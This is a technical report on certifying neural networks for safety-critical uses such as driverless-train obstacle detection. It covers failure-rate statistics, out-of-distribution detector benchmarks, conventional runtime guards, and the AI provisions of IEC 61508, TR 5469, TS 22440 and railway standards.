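The two results do not conflict, because human driving is far from meeting SIL 4. At 20 mph, the American death rate that Zhao and colleagues use comes to 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 22 times the maximum that SIL 4 allows. A car could therefore be much safer than a human driver and still fall far short of SIL 4. Even with no deaths, 270 million miles would not quite be enough to show that the cars' death rate is as low as that of human drivers.

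### When conditions change

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars continued to run on city streets.

The closure changed the conditions on an otherwise ordinary road. A record of many miles on open freeways contains little information about what a car will do when barriers and police vehicles block the road. Several cars also made the same mistake, but the 3/T rule treats failures as separate events. Because there was no collision, a record of crashes alone would show no failure.

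The earlier calculation of a fixed network's miss rate also works with kinds of situation in place of single pictures:

λ = Σ rᵢqᵢ

Here rᵢ is how often situation i arises per hour, and qᵢ is the probability that the function fails in it. A failure-free record puts an upper bound on the whole sum without anyone having to list the situations, but the bound holds only for the frequencies rᵢ that applied during the test.

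Suppose the driverless train's detector has run for 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, and farmers then put up polytunnels along the line. Once every ten years, each train meets a fallen tree hidden by plastic sheeting, and the detector always misses it. That adds 1/87,600, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, failures per hour, which is more than 1,000 times the SIL 4 ceiling. The error bounds for shifted data do not solve this, because calculating them requires correctly labelled data from the new conditions.

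Conservative Bayesian inference can carry some evidence over to new conditions. Zhao and colleagues consider a company that wants to use its car in a second city after the car has driven 69 million miles in the first without a fatality. In their example, that is enough to show that the car is as safe as a human driver in the first city.

| Confidence that the second city is no more dangerous | Further fatality-free miles needed there |
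|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

One per cent of doubt requires 19 million miles. With 20 per cent, the company needs more miles in the second city than it needed in the first, because it starts only with the belief that the second city is no worse, which is weaker than its earlier 90 per cent confidence that the car meets its ambitious target.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works through a milder case, in which a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The aim is to show that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in 1,000. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that the car will do no worse in summer, partly because dangerous scenarios make up 9 per cent of summer driving and 14 per cent of winter driving. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace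 only about 120 summer ones. Further winter evidence adds less and less, because it cannot rule out the possibility that the car does worse in summer.

These methods suit a change that someone has noticed and can describe, such as a new city or season, but the railway may not notice a change such as the first polytunnel.

### Measuring errors on unfamiliar inputs

Engineers could instead try to measure how the failure probabilities qᵢ rise as inputs become less familiar. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) made an early comparison of network error rates with SIL targets. The best image classifiers of the time misclassified more than 1 per cent of ordinary test pictures, which corresponds at best to SIL 1 in low-demand mode. At ten pictures a second, a classifier would need to be 99.999997 per cent accurate to make fewer than one error in 1,000 hours, and even that would not meet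 SIL 1 in continuous mode.

Judging the obstacle detector on every picture is too strict, because each obstacle appears in many pictures. The useful measure is the share of obstacles it misses altogether.

Lohn then tested five networks on 1,000 pictures altered in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkness and covered areas, each at ten strengths. Accuracy mostly fell gradually as the changes became stronger, although the pattern depended on the network and the type of change. Covering many small patches, as falling snow might, reduced accuracy more than covering one large patch of the same total area. Lohn also cites results for the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2, which got 3 per cent of words wrong in one set of clearly read sentences and 43 per cent wrong in recordings with simulated noise. People got 5 per cent and 31 per cent wrong.

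Newer models did much better in the 2025 tests by Li and colleagues, which strengthens Lohn's argument that networks do not simply collapse outside their training data. But a network whose average accuracy declines gradually can still fail completely on a particular object.

Lohn proposed grading inputs from familiar to very unfamiliar, estimating how often each grade occurs, and setting an acceptable failure rate for each. This amounts to estimating the sum of rᵢqᵢ one grade at a time. For the most unfamiliar grade, engineers would have to collect or invent examples that represent objects nobody has seen on the line, and find out how often such objects appear.

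Testing is much more practical for less strict targets. For the 1 per cent probability of failure on demand that the safe.trAIn project considers appropriate, detecting 300 obstacles without a miss is enough, if they are a fair sample of those the trains will meet. A detector that misses one obstacle in 1,000 would pass that test about three times in four, but it would miss about 30 obstacles in the SIL 4 test of 30,000.

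## Can a monitor or a conventional safeguard cover unfamiliar inputs?

Designers can also accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and add equipment that intervenes while it runs. One option is an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which scores how unfamiliar each input is and triggers a safe state, such as stopping the train, when the score passes a threshold. The other is a conventional guard, which limits what the network can make the controlled equipment do. The guard must then meet the required SIL, and the network can have a lower one or none.

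A perfect OOD detector would fix the gap in the FMEA of the driverless train's obstacle detector. The row for "any other picture" would have a known effect, because the train would stop whenever the OOD detector flagged one.

### How a detector scores an input

Most detectors use the outputs or internal features of a network that developers have already trained. These are the main scores:

| Score | What it measures | How the detector could miss the tree in plastic sheeting |
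|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The highest probability the network gives to any class | The network reports "clear" with high confidence |
| Feature distance | How far the input's internal features are from those of the training examples | The features resemble those of wet, empty track |
| Density | How common such inputs are, according to a model fitted to the training data | Most of the picture is ordinary, so the model rates it as common |
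| Ensemble disagreement | How much several separately trained networks differ | All the networks report "clear" |

Confidence doesn't reflect everything the network calculates. With two classes, it depends only on the difference between the outputs, so confidence is the same for outputs of 2 and 0 as for 12 and 10. A variant called the energy score, log(e^f₁ + e^f₂), is 2.1 in the first case and 12.1 in the second.

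A common feature distance is the Mahalanobis distance,

√((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

where h is the input's list of features, μ is the average over the training examples, and Σ describes how the features vary together. A given departure from the average counts for more in a direction in which the training examples hardly vary.

### Error rates in 2026

Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of familiar images, then count its misses, which are the unfamiliar images it also accepts. The number of misses depends on how unfamiliar the images are. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) explains that a standard benchmark separates near-OOD images, which resemble the familiar classes, from far-OOD images, which differ much more.

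*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports near-OOD and far-OOD results for a detector based on a model that matches images with text. With ordinary photos as the familiar data, the detector missed 60.9 per cent of a near-OOD set called NINCO and 18.2 per cent of a far-OOD set of textures. With small colour photos as the familiar data, it missed almost no images of handwritten digits.

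In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested a strong image classifier with each of 21 detectors and took the best detector for each older test set. The miss rate ranged from 1.2 per cent on photos of plants to 48.2 per cent on the hardest full set, and was 16.9 per cent on NINCO. They then built a harder set from 655 mislabelled photos in a well-known collection, such as an aquarium fish labelled as an electric ray. Every combination of model and detector they tried missed at least 51 per cent of these.

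Many of those misses would not matter on a railway, because a train still brakes if its network misclassifies one animal as another. The benchmarks don't measure how many of the network's dangerous errors the detector misses, which is what engineers need to know. But a picture of the tree in plastic sheeting is probably closer to the hard sets than to the handwritten digits, since most of it shows an ordinary railway line.

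Some current detectors compare each image with a list of familiar categories and a list of other things it might show. An experiment by Rozumnyi and colleagues suggests that the second list limits these detectors. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects in the test, the best model's miss rate fell from 51 per cent to 6 per cent. The model's features were therefore mostly good enough to recognise the objects, but somebody had to list them first. The FMEA team had the same problem with the list of input conditions.

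### What a detector can learn from familiar examples

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether better training methods could solve this in general. A developer has examples of familiar inputs but none of the unfamiliar ones. Fang and colleagues call detection learnable if there is a training method A for which

average risk of A's detector − lowest possible risk ≤ ε(n)

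where the risk is the expected cost of errors, the lowest possible risk is the lowest for any detector of the chosen type, and ε(n) shrinks to zero as the number n of familiar examples grows. The same method and the same ε(n) must work for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

Whether this is possible depends on which pairs are allowed:

- If every pair is allowed, detection is not learnable. Some inputs can then be familiar or unfamiliar, and the best way to treat them depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which the training data do not reveal.
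- If familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, detection is still not learnable under fairly mild conditions. The detectors must have limited complexity (a finite VC dimension), there must be no limit on how many different inputs they can accept, and for every input at least one of them must flag it. For fully connected networks, and for detectors based on confidence or energy, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite, and the network must also be large enough.
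- If a fixed minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, detection is learnable with a suitable type of detector.

A digital camera can produce only a finite number of pictures, so the theorem does not rule out a detector for the train. But with six million values per picture and 256 levels for each value, the number of possible pictures has more than 14 million digits. A detector that accepted only exact copies of its training pictures would meet the definition, because with enough examples the training set would eventually include every familiar picture. In practice, new pictures would almost never match a training picture exactly, so the detector would stop the train at once.

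A minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is more promising. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) confirm that it makes detection learnable, at least if the number of examples needed may depend on the familiar distribution. They also prove that no overlap alone is not always enough, even under this weaker definition of learnability. If the minimum distance is τ, their procedure in effect accepts a new input only when it lies within τ of a training example. It therefore never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples accumulate.

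The engineers would have to know τ. In the earlier pixel calculation, a person on the track changed the picture by a distance of 6, and a passing cloud by 122. To catch an unfamiliar object the size of a person, τ could be no more than 6, so the railway would need a training picture within 6 of every ordinary view in every light. Distances between learned features could be far more useful, but only if those features capture what is new about the object.

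Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar limits for AUC, a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, a longer version of their paper. They advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere. Their theorems don't establish how well a particular detector will do on a particular line.

### Differences the network never learned to represent

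The National Academies committee explains that a classifier learns only the features it needs to tell its training classes apart. If a new kind of object differs from the familiar ones in a way that never varied in the training data, the network may have no feature for that difference and so miss that the object is new.

Suppose none of the obstacles in the train's training pictures was glossy or translucent. The network could separate obstacles from clear track by outline and texture, so it had no need to represent gloss. If the tree in its sheeting, x′, then produces the same features as some picture of wet track, x, every score s calculated from those features is also the same:

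if h(x′) = h(x), then s(h(x′)) = s(h(x))

No threshold can separate the two pictures. Developers respond by training on the most diverse data they can get, which is partly why large modern models represent so many objects well. The committee objects that nobody can guarantee the data contain every kind of variation that will matter.

Testing has the same weakness. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) says that evaluators need unfamiliar data representing what the model could meet in the real world, and describes a simple way to create some by leaving a class out of training. The railway could train without any pictures of cows and see whether the detector flags them, but the result would apply only to cows. The committee calls collecting novel inputs paradoxical because developers who have such inputs will usually want to train on them, which makes them no longer novel.

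Developers can hold back some novel inputs, measure the detector's error on them, and estimate how the error will fall as they add more kinds of them. That estimate is valid only if the known novel inputs are representative of future ones. According to the committee's finding 3-7, nobody can check this before deployment.

### One miss in 100,000

Suppose the train meets one unfamiliar hazardous input every 1,000 hours, and each is dangerous if the detector misses it. If m is the share that it misses, the rate of dangerous failure is m/1,000 per hour. SIL 4 requires

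m × 10⁻³ < 10⁻⁸, so m < 10⁻⁵

The detector must miss fewer than 1 in 100,000. Even that leaves nothing for failures of the camera or brakes. The published miss rates give an idea of the distance to this target, although they come from other kinds of image:

| Miss rate | Where it was measured | Dangerous failures per hour | Multiple of the SIL 4 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | Photos of plants | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,200 |
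| 16.9% | NINCO | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 16,900 |
| 51% | The 655 mislabelled photos | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 51,000 |

The network will handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly, which makes the detector's requirement easier to meet. If the network found half of the unfamiliar obstacles, the detector could miss up to 1 in 50,000 of all unfamiliar obstacles, provided that the two did not tend to miss the same ones. But a detector that uses the network's features will probably miss the same ones.

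Showing such a low miss rate is as hard as achieving it. By the rule of three, the engineers would need 300,000 unfamiliar hazardous inputs without a miss to reach 95 per cent confidence. If one such input arrived every 1,000 hours, this would take 3 × 10⁸ hours, the same as a direct test of the whole function. The engineers could build a test collection instead, but finding 3-7 applies to that collection too.

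### The cost of false alarms

A detector that accepts 95 per cent of familiar pictures raises a false alarm on the other 5 per cent. The train's camera takes 36,000 pictures an hour, so the detector would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour. If the railway could tolerate only one false alarm every 1,000 hours, the detector could reject no more than 1 in 36 million familiar pictures.

A lower false alarm rate means more misses. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar pictures follow two bell curves of equal width, as far apart as the NINCO result implies:

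| Threshold set for | Familiar pictures rejected | Unfamiliar pictures missed |
|---|---|---|
| The usual benchmark | 5% | 16.9% |
| One false alarm per 1,000 hours | 1 in 36 million | 99.8% |
| The SIL 4 miss rate | 95% | 1 in 100,000 |

With the last setting, the train would hardly move. The bell curves are an assumption, and the extreme values depend heavily on it, but the curves do fit one further measurement. Under them, the detector would score an unfamiliar photo as less familiar than a familiar one in 96.7 per cent of random pairs, the figure Rozumnyi and colleagues report for NINCO.

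Designers can reduce the trade-off by combining results from several pictures. If the train braked only after 20 alarms in a row, isolated false alarms would do no harm, though the wait would use up two of the 8.6 seconds the train has to spare. But consecutive pictures are nearly identical, so a false alarm at a particular bridge might last for 50 pictures and return every day.

They can also choose a milder response than stopping. The National Academies committee suggests that a car that cannot identify an object 100 m ahead should slow down and move closer. A train that slows from 80 to 40 km/h shortens its stopping distance from 309 m to 77 m. Even when an unfamiliar picture turns out to be harmless, developers can label it and use it for retraining. The committee considers this continuous collection and retraining necessary for any system that will keep meeting new things.

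### Conventional guards

A safeguard can work without determining whether an input is familiar. In runtime assurance, a pattern that the standards organisation ASTM has described for unmanned aircraft, a simple monitor checks the system while a complex function controls it. If the system approaches a limit, the monitor transfers control to a backup that engineers have verified by conventional methods.

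Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, describe a version that adds a learned controller to an existing plant. In each control cycle, the monitor reads the state of the plant and decides whether the learned controller or the old control logic will act next. If the plant has no separate safety function, the engineers have to show that:

1. the monitor detects the approach to an unsafe state in time;
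2. the old logic can avoid that state once it has control;
3. neither the learned controller nor the monitor can stop the old logic from working.

A speed limit is a case where this works. Suppose a neural network drives a train to save energy, and the train must stop before a red signal. The guard needs the speed v, the distance d to the signal, the available deceleration a and the delay t before the brakes act. It applies the brakes when

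v²/2a + vt ≥ d

At 80 km/h, with a deceleration of 0.8 m/s² and a delay of one second, the guard brakes 331 m before the signal. Until then, it does not restrict the network. The guard's inputs fall into a few classes, so its FMEA has a closed list. The European Train Control System already protects trains this way against errors by human drivers, for whom nobody calculates a PFH.

A neural network can control a chemical reactor if a pressure switch and a relief valve enforce the pressure limit independently of it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system detects when the aircraft is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system takes over.

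Guards can also check a network's inputs and outputs directly if the network has only a few. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that estimates the angle of an electric motor's rotor from four numbers, which represent the motor's currents and voltages. Each number has physical limits, so a few lines of conventional code can reject any reading outside the tested range. The code can also check the network's outputs, the sine and cosine of the angle, because their squares must add up to 1. It can reject sudden jumps in the angle too, since at the test motor's 6,000 rpm the rotor turns only 3.6 degrees in a ten-thousandth of a second. These checks would miss a small, steady error in the angle, and the range check would accept an unusual combination of four ordinary values. For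 a network this small, a formal verifier might cover such combinations.

IEC 61508 lets the guard take over the learned component's SIL if the guard is sufficiently independent of that component. Morikawa and Matsubara explain that engineers must use an FMEA to look for causes that could disable both and failures that could spread from one to the other, and must remove any they find. The engineers can then treat the learned component as not safety-related and develop the guard to the component's original SIL.

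A simple guard has a further advantage over a second neural network. Let p be the probability that the network fails on a demand, and q the probability that the guard's design contains any fault at all. Apart from random hardware failures, the probability that both fail on a demand is at most

p × q

This holds even if the network and a faulty guard tend to fail on the same inputs, because a guard without faults fails on none. If the network fails on 1 demand in 100 and the guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a design fault, the product is 10⁻⁵. Engineers can credibly claim such a low chance of a fault only for a guard simple enough to understand completely.

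### When the guard has to recognise a pedestrian

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what a system does from how it perceives its surroundings. Conventional software can act as a guard by checking whether a planned manoeuvre would hit any object on the car's map. But if a neural network drew the map and left out a pedestrian, the guard can approve a manoeuvre that would hit her. Giving the guard its own neural network for recognising pedestrians might help, but engineers would then need the same evidence for that network that they could not supply for the first.

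Winther and Fredriksen are more optimistic. They suggest that radar or laser scanners with simple rules can prevent collisions, because such a guard only has to detect that something is there. For the train, it could detect any solid object in the space ahead, including a tree in plastic sheeting. But if the scanner reliably detects objects only up to 100 m away, the train can travel at no more than about 45 km/h and still stop in time. The guard might also brake for birds, blowing leaves or an empty cardboard box.

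Bloomfield and Rushby think that emergency braking alone cannot make a self-driving car safe. They cite tests in which current braking systems helped against rear-end collisions but did nothing against sideways collisions at junctions, and they point out that simple guards react late and abruptly. They conclude that designers must choose between conventional guards, whose interventions may be too crude, and guards with learned perception, which nobody can verify to the necessary level.

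Bloomfield and Rushby recommend layers of protection to make the crude guard tolerable. A nuclear plant has a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the running plant within a safe range, and a shutdown system that guarantees safety. In a car, the first two layers could use different learned systems, and the third would be a conventional emergency guard. The learned safety layer might change lanes early to avoid the cardboard box, so that the emergency guard never has to brake for it. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the difference between the learned layers to reduce how often the guard has to act, but they do not rely on it for high assurance, because nobody can show that those layers fail independently.

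They also propose giving each micro-ODD its own conventional guard. Radar and emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while a motorway might need a guard that senses further ahead and controls speed. Another component has to recognise which domain the car is in, and it needs assurance too. Recognising the domain is easier on a railway, where a train's position shows whether it is in a depot, at a station or on the open line.

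Changing the environment can remove the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a shuttle bus on its own isolated track would not need sophisticated perception. A railway could fence its line and replace level crossings with bridges, although a tree could still fall onto the track.

### Reliability or safety?

Winther and Fredriksen argue that using AI in safety-critical systems is often more a reliability issue than a safety issue. If an independent safety function already protects the plant, a bad decision by the learned controller causes a needless shutdown, not an injury. The controller could keep learning in service, since the safety case treats it as a black box. They add that requiring the AI itself to be safe could restrict it so much that it loses its advantages.

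This is convincing where the safety function already exists, but an unreliable controller can still mean that function has to be more reliable. The tank in the earlier example has one demand in 5 years and a tolerable limit of one failure in 10,000 years, so a protective function tested yearly could have a dangerous failure rate of up to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a learned controller pushed the pressure to the limit every month, almost any failure of the protective function would lead to excess pressure before the next test. Its failure rate would then have to be ten times lower, 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is just short of SIL 4. Winther and Fredriksen's monitor helps because it returns control to the old logic before the protective function has to act.

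The argument does not apply to the obstacle detector on the driverless train. No conventional function detects obstacles 500 m ahead, and the network replaces the driver who watched for them. Its misses therefore affect safety unless the railway adds a guard and accepts the resulting lower speed.

### When stopping is not safe

Both designs need a safe state. For the turbine it is a closed steam valve, and for a train it is usually a standstill. But a train that stops in a tunnel because of smoke may leave its passengers in greater danger than if it had continued to the next station. After a storm, a detector might also stop every train on the network at once.

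Road vehicles have the same difficulty. Bloomfield and Rushby cite dozens of reports of robotaxis obstructing emergency services in San Francisco. They also describe an accident in which a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi then dragged the victim for several yards while trying to pull over, which is normally a sensible response to a collision. Shutting down a nuclear reactor also takes more than one action, because the fuel continues to produce heat and needs cooling.

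An aircraft in flight cannot stop. If a neural network guides its landing and a monitor rejects the camera image 60 m above the runway, a backup system has to land the aircraft or make it climb away for another attempt. The backup needs its own instruments, enough fuel and a clear path, and it must work at the integrity level required for the landing. If the airport has a conventional landing system, the backup can use it. If the airline chose the network because the airport has none, the aircraft can still climb away, but it needs another airport within range where it can land without the network.

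## What do the standards allow today?

In mid-November 2026, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 was still in force. Its only entry on AI is in Part 3, which covers software. Table A.2 in that part lists techniques for designing a program's architecture, including "artificial intelligence – fault correction". The table makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4.

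### What "not recommended" means

Developers may use a technique that is not recommended at their SIL, but they should explain their reasons during safety planning and get the assessor's agreement.

The entry also covers only fault correction, although Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* summarises it as advice against using any AI above SIL 1. Part 7 of the standard describes AI fault correction as software that forecasts faults, corrects them and supervises the system, using rules that developers can derive from the specification and check against it. This description fits the expert systems of the 1990s better than a neural network. Table A.2 gives the same rating to dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges its own software after a failure.

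In the turbine trip, AI fault correction might mean a program that detects a drifting speed sensor, estimates the true speed from the steam pressure and keeps the turbine running. The driverless train's obstacle detector performs the safety function itself rather than correcting faults, and on a strict reading Table A.2 has no entry for it.

This does not help the obstacle detector's developers much, because the rest of Part 3 still applies. At SIL 4 the standard highly recommends many techniques that do not work on a trained network, such as tracing requirements through the design. Developers who leave out a highly recommended technique have to justify that to the assessor too. The detector's developers would need many such justifications, and for unfamiliar pictures they would have no error bound or failure rate to replace the missing evidence.

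### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469, the technical report from ISO/IEC (2024), is the first attempt by the international committees to fill this gap. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. As a technical report, it contains information and no requirements, so a developer cannot claim compliance with it. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

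- **Class I:** developers can build and review the technology using existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards cover only part of what is needed, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows a set of methods that would make up the difference.

One product can contain technology from several classes. ISO/IEC give the example of a neural network that runs on C++ libraries. The libraries are in class I because reviewers can check them like any other program. The deep learning model is more likely to be in class II or III.

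The report also grades how much the AI can affect safety. The railway examples in this table are invented:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the railway |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make decisions automatically | The obstacle detector applies the brakes |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make its decisions | A network logs dirt on the camera lens for maintenance staff |
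| B1 | Helps only with development, and the resulting function can decide automatically | An AI tool writes part of the emergency braking program |
| B2 | Helps only with development, and the resulting function cannot decide automatically | An AI tool writes a program that displays warnings to a controller |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A network drives the train to save energy, which changes how often the speed guard has to act |
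| D | Has no effect on the safety function because designers have kept the two apart | A network on a separate computer predicts passenger numbers |

Existing standards are sufficient at level D for any class of AI. At every other level, class I technology can follow existing standards, class II technology needs additional requirements, and there is no known way to reduce the risk of class III technology sufficiently.

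Whether level A1 or A2 applies depends on what the rest of the system does with the result. An out-of-distribution detector that only records unfamiliar images for later training would be at level A2. If the detector stops the train, safety depends on its automatic decision, so level A1 fits better.

The levels also restrict whether a network may keep learning in service, which the report allows only at level D. Winther and Fredriksen suggested that a learned controller could continue to learn because an independent safety function protects the plant. But a controller that pushes the tank's pressure to its limit more often makes the safety function act more often, and ISO/IEC use a change in the demand rate as their example of level C. The developers would therefore have to stop the controller from learning before it enters service, or show that it cannot affect the safety function.

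TR 5469 covers only guards and protective devices. IEC 61508 puts these second in its order of preference for reducing risk, after inherently safe design and ahead of information for users. Fencing the line so that the train meets fewer obstacles would be inherently safe design, and TR 5469 has no method for using AI for that kind of design.

### Classifying a braking network and an obstacle detector

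If the answer from the earlier braking-distance network triggers the brakes, that network is at level A1. Its class is open to argument.

The case for class I is good because a ReLU network with one input is exactly a chain of straight line segments, so engineers can list the points where the segments meet in an ordinary table. Reviewers can check that table against the braking law, and the finished program can use it instead of the network. This fits ISO/IEC's general observation that developers can show compatibility with functional safety requirements when a known scientific relationship connects a function's inputs to its output.

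The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, have five inputs and far too many pieces for anyone to read. Existing standards would cover the specification, the computer and the tests. A formal verifier could prove properties that reviewers cannot check by reading the parameters. Because this combines existing standards with an additional method, it is class II, provided the proved properties are enough to prevent a collision.

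The obstacle detector is also at level A1, but its class depends on the target it must meet, because the definition of class II refers to the *necessary* risk reduction. For the safe.trAIn project's target of missing at most 1 per cent of obstacles, a few hundred representative tests could provide much of the evidence the detector still lacks, so class II is plausible. At SIL 4, the same network is in class III because no known method provides the evidence.

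The scheme is of limited help to an assessor. Developers can put the detector in class II only if they already have methods that achieve the required risk reduction, and finding those methods was their original problem. The classification still helps separate the parts that need new evidence from the parts that don't.

### The three-stage realisation principle

For technology that cannot directly show compliance with existing standards, TR 5469 divides the work into three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and people, and processing inputs to generate outputs. At each stage, developers choose the properties they need, select methods to achieve them and derive acceptance criteria.

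Applied to the obstacle detector, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Property needed | Method | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire data | The pictures represent what the train will meet | Ask drivers about debris, film in every season | A minimum number of pictures for each listed condition |
| Induce knowledge | The network finds obstacles in new pictures | Train it, then test it on separate journeys | A maximum miss rate on the test pictures |
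| Generate outputs | The report arrives in time and the train responds safely | Timer, lens check, conventional guard | A maximum delay and a proven stopping distance |

The criteria for timing and stopping distance follow from physics, but those for the data and the miss rate still do not cover unfamiliar inputs such as the tree in plastic sheeting. Developers can use the principle to identify where they need a criterion. For unfamiliar inputs, however, it does not provide the number to meet or a way to show that the network meets it.

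ISO/IEC list the lack of an advance specification, limited test coverage, unpredictable behaviour and drift among the problems in verifying learned functions. Their remedies include supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits, redundancy and statistical evaluation. They also warn that training on a growing number of common cases can steer a function away from rare but real behaviour.

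### The third edition of IEC 61508

The IEC has spent several years revising the standard. It circulated drafts of the third edition for a vote in February 2025. It registered the final draft of Part 3 for formal approval on 1 June 2026, and the final vote on Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November. In mid-November, the IEC's project record still listed Part 1 as in development. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027.

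The 2025 drafts adopted the classes from TR 5469 under the name "software technology classes", and IEC added definitions of them to Part 4. In the draft of Part 1, IEC stated how the standard would treat each class:

- It applies to class I software.
- It applies to class II software in combination with the additional requirements in a separate document, ISO/IEC TS 22440.
- The concept of a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, including class III.

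The draft of Part 1 did not include class III software in its scope, but IEC stated in the draft of Part 3 that the software requirements apply to classes I, II and III. The scope posted for public comment repeated this and referred readers to TR 5469 and TS 22440 for details.

If the two drafts are read literally, neither gives the obstacle detector's developers a way to claim SIL 4. The Part 1 wording puts class III software outside the standard, so they cannot claim compliance. The Part 3 wording requires them to comply, but class III is defined as software for which nobody knows adequate methods of meeting the requirements.

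The summaries of the final text do not show which wording survived. IEC's summary of Part 1 lists a clarification on AI in the scope among the main changes, with references to external guidance, but doesn't mention class III. IEC's summary of Part 3 doesn't mention AI, whereas the 2025 draft listed a change that limited everything on AI to references in the scope. That change implies that the old row on fault correction would be removed from Table A.2. If it is, the new edition will have no "not recommended" entry for AI, and a developer might mistake the deletion for permission.

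The provision on hardware is sensible but also easy to misread, because a SIL calculation for the hardware doesn't include the network's own errors.

Several other changes in the final Part 3 matter for learned functions, although most of them are not specific to AI:

- The edition clarifies the requirements on formal methods and refers to the IEC's 2024 specification on mathematical and logical techniques. Developers of small networks could find this useful, because proof is their strongest evidence.
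- Developers now have to analyse software failures while they design the architecture, instead of during the later safety assessment. For a train, that is early enough to add a guard or a second kind of sensor.
- New requirements cover regression testing, which checks that a change, such as retraining, has not broken something that used to work.
- A new annex sets requirements for the offline tools that developers use to produce software.

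A separate annex covers "data driven systems", a phrase that people often use for machine learning, but its headings in the draft concern systems with a few configurable parameters and systems with comprehensive configurability. One example would be a signalling program that reads a table of track lengths, each of which an engineer can check against the track. A network's parameters have no such individual meaning, so treating them as configuration data would not make them easier to verify.

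### TS 22440

TS 22440, a three-part series, is meant to turn TR 5469's ideas into requirements. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can contain requirements, but it has less standing than a full international standard.

Part 1 contains the requirements. According to ISO/IEC's project description, it covers terminology, properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures, and developers are meant to use it alongside an existing functional safety standard. It applies to AI inside a safety function, to conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, such as the speed guard around an energy-saving network, and to AI tools that help develop or verify safety functions.

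Part 2 gives guidance on the same subjects, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body. Part 3 consists of worked examples. BSI says the series applies to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning and general advice on how security threats can affect safety.

The comment period on the committee draft of TS 22440 Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. At the end of June, the safety firm Reynolds & Moore still described the specification as a draft that could change. The firm expects TS 22440 to become the first international standard specifically for the functional safety of AI in industry, for uses such as recognising objects and detecting anomalies.

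If the third edition keeps the draft wording of Part 1 and appears before TS 22440, it will refer developers of class II functions to unpublished requirements. Until those requirements are published, developers can only agree a set of methods with their assessor, as the 2010 edition already specifies for anyone using a technique that is not recommended.

### Cars, railways and aircraft

The car industry addresses this gap with ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken and the software works as designed. The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, change the design to deal with those they find, and test for unknown ones until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The tree in plastic sheeting is an unknown hazardous scenario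 under this scheme, whereas an FMEA has no category for it. However, the standard gives no way of knowing how many such scenarios remain.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance specific to AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI, manage their data sets through a defined life cycle and build an argument that the finished system meets those requirements.

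UL 4600, the American standard that Gleirscher and colleagues used for their freight train detector, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. The standard specifies what developers must argue but lets them decide how. Its preface states that conformance does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

The European railway software standard, EN 50716, is stricter. Its table of architecture techniques lists machine learning, with no recommendation at basic integrity and a rating of "not recommended" at every SIL. A draft amendment from April 2026, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, would leave these ratings unchanged. The committee considered standards for AI too immature to justify relaxing the ratings, so it only added guidance.

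The amendment lists four problems that the committee is not yet confident anyone can solve, even with techniques under development. The first three are ensuring that the training data are complete and accurate enough, verifying trained software whose structure developers cannot analyse, and confirming that the network has learned the right function. The fourth is that small, deliberate changes to an input can mislead a network that has learned correlations instead of causes.

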